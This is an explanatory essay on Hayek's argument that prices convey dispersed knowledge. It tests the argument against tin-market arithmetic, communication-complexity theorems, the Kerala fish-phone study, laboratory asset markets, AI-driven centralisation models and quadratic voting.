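# What prices reveal about knowledge and strength of preference, and whether AI systems should follow them

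## Hayek's tin market

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that market prices put to use knowledge that is scattered among many people and that no single mind holds. His twelve-page paper *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) is the best-known statement of this idea. When it appeared, economists had been arguing for twenty-five years over whether a planning board could run a complex economy without markets. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner held that a board with enough information could set prices and production targets itself. Hayek asked how the information would reach the board, a problem even for competent and honest planners.

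### What the person on the spot has to know

Suppose one person had all the relevant information, including everybody's preferences and what resources there were. Finding the best use of those resources would then be a matter of logic, and Hayek grants that economists had already solved that problem. Their solution is that the rate at which people would swap one good for another must be the same in every use. If a bakery would give up a sack of flour for two sacks of coal, and the household next door would give five sacks of coal for it, trading it for three leaves both better off. Such trades can continue until the rates are equal.

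No one person has all the facts from which the calculation starts. Different people hold different pieces of them, and these pieces are incomplete and often contradict one another. Hayek argues that an economist who assumes a single mind holds all the facts has assumed away the problem.

Hayek grants that a well-chosen committee of experts might command the best scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules. But much of what matters in business, he argues, is dispersed knowledge, facts about local and passing circumstances that only a few people hold. Someone might know of a half-idle machine, or of surplus stock that could be used during an interruption in supply. A shipper who fills the empty holds of tramp steamers makes a living from such facts, as does an arbitrageur, who buys a good where it is cheap and sells it where it is expensive.

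Having all these people send reports to a central authority would raise two difficulties. The first is time. Hayek thinks economic problems arise only from change, and that most changes are small and daily, as when A fails to deliver and B steps in at once. He thinks national totals stay steady because people make such repairs all day long, though the steadiness tempts economists to think that little is happening underneath. The second difficulty is that statisticians arrive at totals by treating unlike things as the same. They put tin at the port and tin behind a washed-out road in the same column, even though the decision may depend on that difference. Hayek concludes that knowledge of this kind by its nature cannot enter statistics, so no central authority can receive it in that form.

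The decision therefore has to rest with the "man on the spot". But he knows little beyond his own surroundings, and almost anything that happens in the world might affect what he ought to do. Hayek argues that the man needs to know how much harder each thing has become to get, compared with the other things he uses or could use. He does not need to know why one size of screw has become scarce, or why skilled labour is hard to find this month. Hayek adds that even a planner who knew everything would attach a number to each resource and consult those numbers, rather than think the whole economy through again at every small change. A market price is such a number, and buyers and sellers arrive at it without anyone holding all the data.

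### One shortage, with figures

In Hayek's example, a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or a source of supply disappears. He gives no figures, so the ones below are invented.

At $20 a kilogram, users take 1,000 tonnes of tin a month and suppliers deliver 1,000. Then a mine that produced 100 of those tonnes floods. The merchants who bought from it bid for tin elsewhere, and the price rises until lower use and extra supply together make up the 100 tonnes.

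| Who | What they know about their own affairs | Price per kg at which they change course | Tonnes a month found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solder maker | Some customers will accept an alloy with less tin | $22 | 15 (less use) |
| Pot-menders in a poor district | Their customers cannot pay more for a repair | $23 | 5 (less use) |
| Cannery | A lacquering line stands idle | $24 | 50 (less use) |
| Scrap dealer | A yard full of old tinplate, costly to strip | $25 | 15 (more supply) |
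| Small mine | A thin seam, not worth digging until now | $25.50 | 5 (more supply) |
| Pewter maker | Buyers of tankards who are willing to wait | $26 | 10 (less use) |

The cannery uses a gram of tin per can, which costs 2 cents at the old price of $20 a kilogram. Lacquer would cost 2.4 cents a can, so when tin rises above $24 a kilogram, the manager starts up the idle lacquer line, although she has not heard of the flood. At $26, buyers use 80 tonnes less and suppliers provide 20 tonnes more. Together these changes cover the 100-tonne shortage, so the price stops rising.

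If the cause were a new electronics plant that wanted 100 tonnes a month, rather than a flooded mine, every line of the table would stay the same and the price would again settle at $26. Hayek calls it very significant that the cause makes no difference to the users. The effects also spread beyond tin. Canneries that switch to lacquer bid up the price of resin, so a furniture maker who uses the same resin thins his varnish. He is even further removed from the flood than the cannery's manager, and neither of them knows about it.

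A planner who tried to collect the third column of the table in advance would have needed the cannery's manager to report her idle lacquering line before anyone knew that tin would run short. Nobody would have had a reason to ask her about it then, and the line might have been busy a month later.

Hayek makes two claims of different strength about how well the market does this, and he does not keep them apart. In one passage he says that a single price brings about the solution that one all-knowing mind might have reached. A page later he says, more modestly, that the adjustments are probably never perfect, and marvels that tens of thousands of people "move in the right direction". He also concedes that the system works less well as prices grow more rigid. If the solder maker had a contract fixing his price at $20 for the whole year, his 15 tonnes would have to come from somebody else, at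 a price above $26. The tin example is a piece of reasoning, so we need evidence, such as the record of fish prices in Kerala, to tell whether real traders adjust as it describes.

### Scarcity is not need

The table lists the pot-menders and the cannery in the same column. The cannery gave up its tin because it had a substitute that cost four-tenths of a cent more per can. The pot-menders gave theirs up because their customers had no more money. Both decisions helped close the gap, and a trader watching the price cannot tell them apart.

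Hayek's wording blurs this. He writes that tin users need not know where "the more urgent need" has arisen, only that others can now employ some of their tin more profitably. Profit and urgency would coincide only if a dollar were worth the same to every buyer. One more dollar usually adds less to a rich person's wellbeing than to a poor person's. A buyer's highest offer is the benefit (v) divided by what a dollar is worth to that buyer in wellbeing (λ), so a rich household can outbid a poor one for a much smaller benefit. Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge doesn't need to assume that the highest bidder has the most urgent need, because users economise on tin in response to others' offers, whatever the reasons for them.

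Hayek later said much of this himself in *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek 2002), a translation of a 1968 lecture. He concedes that the market does not in general ensure that the ends most people regard as more important come before the less important ones. That would require one agreed ranking of ends, which a market order lacks because it serves the purposes of everyone who takes part in it. For the same reason, he refuses to describe its result as a sum of benefits. He borrows Adam Smith's comparison of the market to a game of skill and luck, in which the rules make the total payoff large but leave individual shares partly to chance. He writes that pay rises and falls without regard to the merits of the people concerned. In the tin example, the suppliers who had nothing to do with the flood receive an extra $5.4 million a month for the same 900 tonnes.

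Hayek develops the point about merit in *Equality, Value, and Merit*, a chapter of *The Constitution of Liberty*. He uses "merit" for what makes conduct deserve praise, above all effort and sacrifice, and "value" for what a service is worth to the people who receive it. Buyers pay for value, so a fine voice earns money though its owner did nothing to deserve it. He also recalls a pianist who said he would perform even if he had to pay for the privilege. Hayek regards this mismatch between reward and merit as a condition of freedom, because an authority that rewarded merit would have to judge how well each person had used knowledge it lacks. He allows that a state has good reasons to provide for the weak, the infirm and the victims of unforeseeable disaster, but denies that people have a claim on the wealth of others merely because the others are richer.

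That last view and the tin argument do not depend on each other. But Hayek offers no support for another idea often attached to prices, that spending shows how strongly one person wants something compared with another. Someone who will not add up benefits across people cannot also hold that the highest bidder cares most. An offer does show how one buyer ranks his or her own alternatives, as when the cannery's manager preferred lacquer at $24.

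### How many numbers have to travel

The claim that prices economise on knowledge had no exact form for some thirty years, until Leonid Hurwicz, and Kenneth Mount with Stanley Reiter, supplied one in the 1970s. In their account, an announcer proposes an allocation, which is a list of who gets what, and a price for every good. Each person looks only at their own line and answers yes if they could afford nothing better at those prices. If everyone answers yes, the allocation is Pareto efficient, meaning that no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. As Segal (2006) summarises the result, market equilibrium verifies an efficient allocation with the fewest possible real variables, which here are the numbers in the announcement. James Jordan later added that no other procedure that leaves every participant at least as well off as before achieves this minimum.

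In an economy with 1,000 people and 50 goods, one of which serves as money, there are 49 prices. Each person's trades take another 49 numbers, because the budget determines the fiftieth, and the last person's trades follow from everyone else's. The total is 49 + 999 × 49 = 49,000 numbers, of which any one person has to look at only 98. A full description of one person's tastes over all combinations of 50 divisible goods would be infinitely long.

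The theorem assumes that preferences are convex, which means roughly that people like mixtures at least as well as extremes and that goods can be divided into any amount. It also requires messages to vary smoothly with what they describe. Without that rule, someone could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, though a slight error in transmission might then garble the meaning completely. The theorem applies only to checking a finished proposal, so it covers the $26 at which the tin market settles but not how traders get there from $20. An allocation can also be Pareto efficient even if it leaves the pot-menders with no tin.

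Nisan and Segal (2006) prove in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices* that no procedure can find the most efficient allocation without revealing prices. They measure efficiency by total surplus, the sum of what the parties would pay for what they receive, so a dollar counts the same whoever offers it. Any exchange of messages that finds the allocation with the highest surplus must also reveal supporting prices, at which each party would choose exactly what the allocation assigns.

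To see why, suppose a cannery and a solder maker both want one lot of tin. To prove that the cannery should have it, the messages must establish that the lot is worth at least x to the cannery and at most y to the solder maker, where x is at least as large as y. Any number between the two is then a price at which the cannery buys and the solder maker does not. The proof therefore also supplies a price, even if nobody calls it one. This result holds for people who answer every question truthfully, so it is separate from the familiar point that prices give people a reason to behave well.

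Prices work well in the tin market, but they can fail when goods are indivisible and worth more together than apart. Suppose a government sells two neighbouring radio licences. Firm One would pay $10 million for the pair and nothing for either alone. Firm Two needs only one licence and would pay $6 million for either one. The pair should go to Firm One, but no separate prices for the two licences will achieve this. Each licence must cost at least $6 million to keep Firm Two from buying it, so the pair would cost at least $12 million, which is more than Firm One will pay. The pair needs its own price, different from the sum of the two licence prices, and in general prices may also have to differ from buyer to buyer.

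With L different items there are 2^L − 1 possible bundles. Three items make 7 bundles, ten make 1,023, and thirty make more than a billion. Nisan and Segal show that in the general case between two parties, every bundle needs its own price. An efficient procedure must therefore transmit at least as much information as one party's complete preferences, which removes the economy of knowledge that Hayek admired. Settling for less than the optimum doesn't help much. The seller can always auction everything as a single lot, but guaranteeing a larger share of the surplus than this auction does still requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of items.

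The parties need to communicate less if the items are substitutes in a strict sense, because one price per item is then enough and they can find those prices with a manageable number of messages. Under a slightly weaker condition, that each further item adds less value than the one before, the number of messages becomes unmanageable again. If all L items are identical, exact efficiency takes L numbers, but an allocation as close to efficient as one likes takes a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of L. Tin is close to this last case. One kilogram of a given grade is as good as another and half a delivery is worth roughly half as much, so a single price per kilogram is nearly enough. Hayek called his example simple and commonplace, and it is also close to the best case for his thesis.

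Segal (2007), in *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets*, extends this idea beyond efficiency. The paper finds that, for a large class of rules for choosing among social alternatives, the way to verify a choice with the least communication is to give each person a set of permitted options and check that everyone finds the chosen option the best in their set. The options a person can afford at market prices are one such set, but a rule that aims at something other than money surplus might use different sets.

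### Why anybody would send an engineer to the mine

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz objected that a market cannot be in equilibrium if its prices fully reveal information that is costly to acquire. Suppose a tin merchant can pay an engineer $60,000 to inspect the flooded mine and learn whether it will stay shut for a week or a year. If the answer is a year, he could earn $300,000, before the engineer's fee, by buying 50 tonnes at $20 a kilogram and selling them at $26. But if prices revealed everything, other traders would infer the engineer's report from his first bid, the price would jump to $26 before he had bought anything, and he would lose $60,000. Merchants who foresee this would not hire engineers. The price would then contain no news about the mine, and hiring an engineer would be worthwhile again, so neither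 situation is stable.

Their own answer is that prices reveal part of it. Traders buy and sell for many reasons. A cannery may place a large order before the harvest, or a fund may sell its tin because it needs cash. Other traders therefore can't be sure why the price is rising, and the merchant can buy for a while before they catch on. Suppose he pays $23 on average. He earns $150,000 and keeps $90,000 after paying the engineer. That attracts other merchants with engineers of their own, and their bids push the price up sooner. Merchants stop joining when the profit just covers the engineer's $60,000 fee. This happens at an average purchase price of $24.80, which leaves a profit of $1.20 on each of 50,000 kilograms. By then four-fifths of the news is in the price. If inspections cost half as much, nine-tenths would be.

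Grossman and Stiglitz derive the equivalent for traders who dislike risk. Let c be the cost of the information and let a measure the traders' risk aversion. In equilibrium, someone who sees only the price is left with e^(2ac) times as much uncertainty, measured as a variance, as someone who paid for the information. If ac is 0.05, the factor is about 1.11. It equals 1 only when the information is free.

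This seriously weakens Hayek's stronger claim, that the market reaches the solution an all-knowing mind would reach. His modest claim survives, and his story even has a place for the merchant, since some people learn of the new demand directly and move resources towards it, and the arbitrageur profits from price differences that have not yet closed. Hayek also says in the 1968 lecture that the cost of the discovery procedure is considerable. But he does not explain in his essay how large the unrevealed part is, or who bears it. A manager who watches only the price will sometimes retool for a shortage that does not exist, because the price was moved by a fund buying on a rumour.

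### Moving the knowledge to headquarters

Hayek took it as a fact that local knowledge stays where it is. In *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue that sufficiently powerful AI, meaning systems able to do all the cognitive work that people do, would change this.

Their model concerns ownership inside an organisation and builds on a theory that Sanford Grossman developed with Oliver Hart. One example is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. No contract can cover every contingency, so each party decides how much effort to invest, for instance in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then divide the proceeds according to what each contributes to the possible coalitions. A manager who owns her café can run it alone if talks with headquarters fail, which gives her a reason to invest. If headquarters owns both cafés, it can coordinate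 them, which makes everyone's effort more productive.

Let m be the factor by which coordination raises the return to effort, and let α be the share of the uncoordinated return that a manager could realise on her own. Her incentive contains the term m/6 under central ownership, and 1/6 + α/2 in its place under local ownership. Central ownership therefore certainly produces more if m > 1 + 3α. If α is 0.2, coordination has to raise returns by more than 60 per cent to meet this condition.

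Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model Hayek's case by assuming that nobody can take the manager's knowledge away from her. Even if headquarters owns the ovens, they are useless to it without what she knows. Central ownership would therefore weaken her incentives without strengthening headquarters', so she should own the café. They then suppose that AI can record what she knows, from sales data, transcripts and the traces that experts leave in their work. Once that knowledge can be transferred, headquarters can own it along with the ovens, and the condition m > 1 + 3α applies again.

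The other channel is attention. Suppose headquarters can keep track of only K of N cafés. Central ownership is certain to win if m exceeds (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, that guarantee requires coordination to multiply returns by about 12 if headquarters can follow ten cafés, but by only about 1.2 if AI enables it to follow them all.

Most of the evidence for this argument comes from older information technology. In the 1980s the headquarters of the Mrs. Fields cookie chain had a system that told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987. The four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. This fits the argument, though much else changed in retailing in those decades. A chain that centralises decisions about its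 own shelves also still buys its goods from other firms at a price, and the tin users in Hayek's example belong to different firms with no shared headquarters.

In the 1968 lecture, Hayek also answers the first channel. He says that much of what people know is an ability to detect certain conditions, which they can use effectively only when the market shows which goods people want and how urgently. They could not report this knowledge to a government agency. An AI system that has recorded everything the cannery's manager did last year has captured her habits, but it may lack what she would notice about the lacquering line when tin reaches $24, because she has not noticed it yet. This answer is weaker than it was in 1968, since a capable enough system might notice such things itself, though it would have to be on the spot in some sense.

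Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, discusses the chapter in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*. He accepts that AI may centralise power in organisations, but thinks it equally possible that AI will decentralise it. In a franchise, he points out, headquarters holds much of the knowledge that is hard to write down, in marketing and supply chains, while the manual already covers the local routines. If AI makes knowledge portable, franchisees may acquire the head office's skills and forecast demand themselves. Online marketplaces already coordinate many small sellers who still make their own decisions. He also sees no reason why access to AI should stay confined to the centre, given that 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024.

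Brynjolfsson and Hitzig briefly concede the reverse flow, but reply that coordination will still favour the centre where the parts of a business depend heavily on one another. An AI system that enables a manager to run her café alone raises α. Under their condition, if α rises from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain from coordination needed for central ownership rises from 60 per cent to 180 per cent. The disagreement is over whether AI raises m faster than it raises α, and neither side has measured this.

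In a footnote, Goldfarb doubts that a model of this kind supports conclusions about Hayek, command economies and socialism. The doubt seems right, because the model includes owners and managers but no market price that could convey information between strangers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also say that machines may always struggle to learn one kind of local knowledge perfectly, namely what people want. Digital platforms already rely on predictions of people's preferences, but Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that these predictions work less well when someone's preferences are highly idiosyncratic.

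## Fish prices in Kerala after mobile phones

Unlike the tin users in Hayek's example, sardine fishers in Kerala, a state in south-west India, did not all see the same price in the mid-1990s. Each beach held its own early-morning auction, and a skipper at sea could learn a beach's price only by sailing there. The economist Robert Jensen surveyed fifteen of these beaches before and after mobile phones reached the coast. His study, *The Digital Provide* (2007), is one of the best-known field tests of what happens when traders can suddenly see prices elsewhere.

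### One boat off Badagara

At a quarter to eight on 14 January 1997, eleven boats at Badagara had no buyers left and were dumping their catch in the sea. At Chombala, seven kilometres north of Badagara, sardines cost 9.9 rupees a kilogram (a dollar was worth about 36 rupees) and fifteen buyers were about to leave without enough fish. At Quilandi, fifteen kilometres south of Badagara, the price was 9.8 rupees and another twelve buyers were about to leave short of fish.

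The average boat that day carried 381 kilograms, and fuel for fifteen kilometres cost about 205 rupees. Jensen estimates that a boat landing at Badagara gave up as much as 3,400 rupees, or roughly two days' ordinary profit.

A skipper could sell at only one market a day, because most markets opened at five and closed at eight, a loaded boat was slow, and nobody could afford to store fish overnight. He had to choose the market knowing only his own catch. If it was heavy, he could guess that his neighbours had also done well and that the price at home would be low, but he could not tell how the fishing had gone off the next town.

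Jensen models this with two towns, each equally likely to have a rich or a poor day's fishing. Let x be the skipper's catch, p the price gap when one town has a rich day and the other a poor one, t the fuel cost of the trip, and q the probability he assigns, based on his own catch, to his home waters being rich. If he sails to the other town without further news, he gains xp with probability q/2 and loses xp with probability (1 − q)/2. The trip pays only if (q − ½)xp is greater than t. With invented values of 0.6 for q and 5 rupees per kilogram for p, a boat with 381 kilograms can expect to gain 190 rupees from a trip that costs 205 in fuel, so the skipper stays at home.

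With a phone, the skipper can find out when the other town is short of fish and make the trip only on those days. His expected gain becomes (q/2)(xp − t), or 510 rupees a day with the same figures. A handset cost about 5,000 rupees and calls about 500 a month. As more skippers take fish to the beach with the higher price, the price gap p narrows until the trip is only just worthwhile for the last boat that makes it.

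### Three switch-on dates

Jensen studied a stretch of coast where mobile phone service reached the south in January 1997, the middle in July 1998 and the north in May 2000. Towers in coastal towns covered the sea out to about 25 kilometres, and most of the boats worked within that range. Within a few months of service reaching each area, most boats there had a phone. Jensen's team interviewed 300 fishing units every Tuesday from September 1996 to May 2001.

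Because coverage arrived in stages, Jensen could separate the effect of phones from that of other changes, such as fuel prices or state fisheries policy, by subtracting the change on beaches that still had no phones. In the south, the gap between the highest and lowest prices at five beaches fell by 5.74 rupees a kilogram when coverage began. In the middle zone, which still had no phones, it fell by 0.89 rupees over the same period. The difference of 4.85 rupees is the estimated effect of phones. Jensen could repeat the comparison at the other two dates.

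| | South (1997) | Middle (1998) | North (2000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between dearest and cheapest beach, rupees per kg | 7.60 → 1.86 | 7.30 → 1.79 | 7.60 → 2.56 |
| Boats selling away from their home beach | 0% → 34% | 0% → 36% | 0% → 30% |
| Boats left with an unsold catch | 8% → 0% | 4% → 0% | 6% → 0% |
| Pairs of beaches with a price gap larger than the fuel cost between them | 54% → 3% | 55% → 6% | 58% → 8% |

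Each entry compares the period just before coverage with the period just after it.

The claim that phones caused the change assumes that nothing else affected the zones differently at the same times. The phone companies chose the order in which zones got service by the size of the main town, and Jensen found no separate trends in the zones before phones arrived. Prices converged within weeks of each arrival and showed no comparable break at other times. Another cause would have had to occur three times, each time when phones arrived. Jensen concedes that he cannot rule out trends that began exactly when the phones came. He also could not test directly whether phones changed collusion among traders, though fishers and buyers told him there was none.

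Jensen checked whether the movement of fish was enough to explain the change in prices. After phones arrived, nearly all boats still fished in their home waters and the average catch did not change, but boats changed where they landed their fish. He estimated how price had responded to quantity at each beach before phones, then applied those estimates to the deliveries after phones. This predicted that the price gap would shrink by 4.4 rupees, and it shrank by 5.0.

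Boats earned about 133 rupees more a day after paying for calls and extra fuel, a rise of 8 or 9 per cent. Boats with phones gained 184 rupees. Those without still gained 97, because phone users now took their fish elsewhere on days of glut. Phone users gained more partly because they had bigger boats. Their larger gain also gave skippers a reason to pay for news, just as the tin merchant needed a reason to hire an engineer.

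Consumers gained less. The shop price fell by 0.39 rupees a kilogram, just under 4 per cent, but the estimate is imprecise and the true change could be zero. Jensen measures the benefit to consumers as the most they would have paid for sardines minus what they did pay. He puts it at 0.14 rupees per person per day, or about 4 rupees a month for people who spent 678. He also notes that people who used to wait for very cheap days lost out, because such days no longer came. Because he adds up the benefits in rupees, his figures show that fish moved to where buyers offered more for it, but not whether those buyers needed it more.

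Even with phones, skippers chose where to sell less efficiently than an all-knowing planner could have. Jensen describes a skipper from one town sailing to a beach near a second town, while a skipper from the second does the reverse. A planner who knew every catch would have saved them both fuel. The result supports Hayek's modest claim, that traders move in the right direction, better than his stronger one.

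### Who can sail to the better beach

In 2012, eleven years after Jensen's survey ended, Janaki Srinivasan and Jenna Burrell did fieldwork at Chaliyam, the southernmost of his fifteen beaches. They spent three months in Kerala and held 80 formal interviews with fishers, buyers, auctioneers and union members. In *On the Importance of Price Information to Fishers and to Economists* (2015), they report that people did use phones to choose where to land, but that those who did were mainly the owners of the largest boats.

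These were ring-seine units, in which a crew of 45 to 50 surrounds a shoal with a long net. On a good day one unit could fill up to four carrier boats with four to six tonnes each. A price difference of one rupee a kilogram was worth 5,000 rupees on a five-tonne load. Gillnet boats, with four or five people, brought back 400 to 500 kilograms of mixed fish, so the same difference was worth about 450 rupees to them, which extra fuel and time could easily use up. One gillnet owner had sold elsewhere only five or six times in the past year, each time because he was already fishing near there. Many fishers told the researchers they preferred to sell quickly at a beach they knew and go home to rest.

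Credit also affected where fishers sold their catch. An investor who helped pay for a boat got the right to auction its catch on his beach for a commission. Ring-seine owners borrowed from investors at several beaches, so they had an auctioneer wherever they chose to land, while a gillnet owner usually had only one investor. Fishers phoned these auctioneers, and Srinivasan and Burrell found no fisher who sold to a stranger simply because the stranger offered the best price. They also found loans that required a boat's owner to sell to the lender, and buyers who joined together to push prices down. Fishers in Jensen's survey had reported no such restrictions.

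The two accounts may differ because the trade changed after 2001, or because a weekly questionnaire about prices missed the restrictions. Interviews from 2012 cannot settle which. But lenders cannot have restricted where every boat sold in Jensen's period, since about a third of them began to sell elsewhere once they had phones. His result also doesn't require every skipper to follow prices. If enough large boats leave a glutted beach, the price there recovers for those who stay, and this is how boats without phones came to earn more. Srinivasan and Burrell found no reason to reject his central finding about market efficiency.

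Srinivasan and Burrell's work does weaken the general lesson many readers drew from Kerala, that fishers or farmers need only be told the price. In earlier decades, financiers on this coast lent money to boat owners and took the catch at whatever price they chose. A skipper who owed them money could have learned of a better offer by phone, but he would not have been allowed to accept it. From the 1980s, fishers' cooperatives lent money for boats and appointed auctioneers who worked for the fishers, and migrants' earnings from the Gulf gave boat owners other sources of capital. Srinivasan and Burrell argue that these changes gave fishers the freedom to accept better offers, which phones then made valuable. They criticise text-message price services, now common in many countries, for assuming that people can act on a price without such arrangements.

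### When traders cannot tell what a price means

A skipper who hears that sardines cost 9.9 rupees at Chombala can decide whether to sell there by multiplying the price by his catch and subtracting the cost of fuel, without knowing why the price is 9.9 rupees. For other decisions, people need to know the fact behind the price, such as how long a flooded mine will stay shut. Outside a laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a price reveals such a fact, because researchers rarely know what each trader knew.

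Plott and Sunder (1988), in *Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets*, solved this by giving traders the information. Students traded certificates that paid a dividend at the end of each period, which depended on which of three states, X, Y or Z, had come up. If it was X, half the traders learned that it was not Y and the other half that it was not Z. Nobody knew the state, but two traders with different clues could have worked it out together. Traders could communicate only by calling out bids and offers. The fully informed price is the one that would result if everyone knew both clues.

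In the simplest design, every trader received the same dividends. If the dividend is equally likely to be 50, 240 or 490 francs, the laboratory's currency, a trader who has ruled out 50 expects 365, the average of the other two. One who has ruled out 240 expects 270, and one who has ruled out 490 expects 145. When the true dividend is 50, nobody holds the clue "not 50", so nobody wants to pay more than 270. An attentive trader can notice the missing high bids and work out that the certificate is worth 50. The working-paper version, Plott and Sunder (1983), reports prices from a market with these dividends and slightly different odds. In the last five periods of that market, the average prices were 240, 240, 50, 489 and 489 francs, and the true dividends were 240, 240, 50, 490 and 490.

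Another design still had one certificate, but it paid different amounts to different people. The dividends in one of these markets were as follows.

| | State X | State Y | State Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 traders | 240 | 50 | 590 |
| Type 2 traders | 450 | 170 | 110 |
| Type 3 traders | 190 | 310 | 390 |
| Fully informed price | 450 | 310 | 590 |

The fully informed price is the highest dividend in each column, because the traders who receive it would outbid everyone else. In the experiment, prices drifted upwards over the session and ended at about the same level whichever state had come up. Across markets with this design, a model in which traders used only their own clues predicted prices better than the fully informed model.

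Suppose somebody bids 300 francs. A type 1 trader who has ruled out Y expects 415, a type 2 trader who has ruled out Z expects 310, and a type 3 trader who has ruled out X expects 350. All three would gladly buy at 300, but each has a different clue. When everyone received the same dividends, a bid of 300 could sensibly come only from somebody who had ruled out 50. Here the bid might reflect what the bidder knows or how much the certificate pays that bidder, and nobody can tell the two apart from the price. The students also didn't know one another's dividends, so they couldn't have drawn up the table. The tin price in the example of the cannery and the pot-menders was ambiguous in a similar way.

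Plott and Sunder then kept the differing dividends but split the certificate into three, each of which paid out in only one state. If the state is X, half the traders know that the Y certificate is worthless, whatever it would have paid them, and will sell it at any price above zero. The other half will do the same with the Z certificate. The obvious explanation for a collapsing price is now that some traders know the certificate is worthless, so a trader who has ruled out Y can watch Z fall and conclude that the state is X. After the first few periods, prices of the two worthless certificates were close to zero and the third was near its fully informed price. In two sessions, the experimenters later returned the same traders to a single certificate. In one of these, the average distance from the fully informed price doubled, from 71 to 144 francs, although the traders had more practice by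 then.

Later attempts make the two successes look less secure. In *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information*, Corgnet, Deck and colleagues (2019) repeated both successful designs, with the original dividends and hand-run auctions, and collected four times as much data. They did not find the same strong support for fully informed prices. In a further paper, *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?*, Corgnet and colleagues tried a new combination of features from the original experiments, and prices reliably pooled the clues. They conclude that such pooling is fragile and should be expected only in limited circumstances. Even when a market's design makes it possible to infer the truth from prices, traders still have to make that inference.

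Sardines were sold the morning they were caught, and the price per kilogram was all a skipper needed to compare two beaches. Prices can spread local information this quickly when people can see them, are free to act on them, and are trading something whose price reflects the relevant information. On the Kerala coast, phones let skippers learn the prices, and cooperatives and competing lenders had already given many boats a choice of beach. In Plott and Sunder's markets, everyone could see the price and was free to trade, yet when dividends differed between traders, prices came close to the correct values only once there was a separate certificate for each possible state.

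## Quadratic voting in Colorado and California

A bid for a crate of sardines depends on how much the bidder wants the fish and on how much money he has. One way to separate the two is to give everyone the same amount of an artificial currency, credits that they can spend only on influencing a set of group decisions. If people have to choose where to spend their credits, their choices may show preference intensity, which is how strongly a person prefers one option to another.

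Quadratic voting is the best-known scheme of this kind. A voter spends n² credits to cast n votes on an issue, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and ten take 100. The economist Glen Weyl proposed it in 2012, and Posner and Weyl (2017) trace its roots to work on public goods from around 1980 and earlier.

### Why the cost is squared

Suppose a voter has 100 credits to divide between two issues, and winning is worth 3 units to her on the first and 4 on the second. If each extra vote raises her chance of winning by the same small amount on either issue, she wants to maximize 3x + 4y, where x and y are her votes on the two issues and x² + y² = 100.

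Each additional vote costs more than the one before. Going from n votes to n + 1 costs 2n + 1 credits, so the seventh vote costs 13 credits and the ninth costs 17. If she can buy small fractions of a vote, the price at x votes is 2x credits per vote. With x votes on the first issue and y on the second, she gets the most from her budget when the last credit brings the same benefit on both issues, which means 3/(2x) = 4/(2y), or y = 4x/3. Substituting this into the budget, x² + y² = 100, gives 25x²/9 = 100, so x = 6 and y = 8. She spends 36 credits on the first issue and 64 on the second, and her votes are in the same ratio as her values.

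Casella and Sanchez (2017), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, derive the general formula, in which a voter with B credits and values v₁, v₂ and so on casts √B × vₖ / √(v₁² + v₂² + …) votes on issue k.

If every vote cost one credit, each credit would always bring her a value of 4 on the second issue and 3 on the first. She would put all 100 votes on the second, and nobody could tell from her ballot that she cared almost as much about the first. Under quadratic voting, each additional vote on an issue costs more than the last, so she eventually stops and spends her remaining credits elsewhere. According to The Big Questions' *Quadratic Voting* (2018), an economics blog post, essentially no cost function other than a quadratic one leads people to buy votes in proportion to their values.

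Her votes also depend on how likely she thinks they are to change each result. If she thinks an extra vote is only half as likely to change the result on the second issue, she will act as if that issue were worth 2 rather than 4. She then casts about 8.3 votes on the first issue and 5.5 on the second, even though she still cares more about the second.

### Five voters

Three people with these values prefer option A on the first issue and cast 6 votes each. Two others care only about the first issue, prefer option B, and put all their credits on it, which gives them 10 votes each. B wins 20 to 18, although A would have won an ordinary vote three to two.

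The ballots do not show whether B should win. If the two B voters value the issue at 5 each, B is worth 10 in total and A is worth 9, so B is the better choice. But if they value it at only 1 each, B is worth 2 and A is still worth 9. They cast 10 votes each in both cases because they have no other use for their credits. Credits therefore show how much a person cares about an issue relative to their other concerns, but not which person cares more.

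In the formula, this comes from dividing by √(v₁² + v₂² + …), which equals 5 for each of the three A voters. Casella and Sanchez point out that the side with the larger total value will win if this quantity is similar for everyone, as it may be when there are very many issues. It will also win if we decide that everyone's concerns should carry the same total weight. The second condition is a reasonable view about fairness, but we can't confirm it from ballots.

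With only one issue, voters can't show how strongly they feel. Everyone who has a preference spends all 100 credits on it and casts 10 votes, so A wins by 30 to 20, as it would in a plain majority vote. To measure strength of preference, a group needs several issues, or credits that voters can save. The Big Questions describes a version favoured by Weyl in which each voter receives, say, 100 credits a year to use on whatever referendums come up.

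### Buying votes with dollars

Voters can also pay in money, and then a single issue is enough, because people with weak opinions would rather keep their dollars. If each vote is worth N dollars to someone and V votes cost V² dollars, their net gain is NV − V², which is largest at V = N/2. Someone with twice as much at stake therefore buys twice as many votes.

Lalley and Weyl (2014) analyse this version in *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* and find that it is asymptotically efficient. As the electorate grows, the loss from wrong decisions becomes negligible compared with the best possible result, in which the side with the larger total value in dollars wins. Their proof is harder than the arithmetic above, which assumes that an extra vote gives every voter the same chance of changing the outcome. Lalley and Weyl show that these chances differ in equilibrium. According to Casella and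 Sanchez's summary, almost everyone still buys votes in proportion to their values, and although a few people with extreme values may behave differently, they do not ruin efficiency.

The result also holds only if voters' values are independent of one another. Liang (2020) shows in *Quadratic Voting with Asymmetric Information about Policy Effects* that without this condition the scheme does not always come close to efficiency, even in a large population. Values could be linked if, for example, everyone's opinion of a dam depends on the same uncertain fact about flooding.

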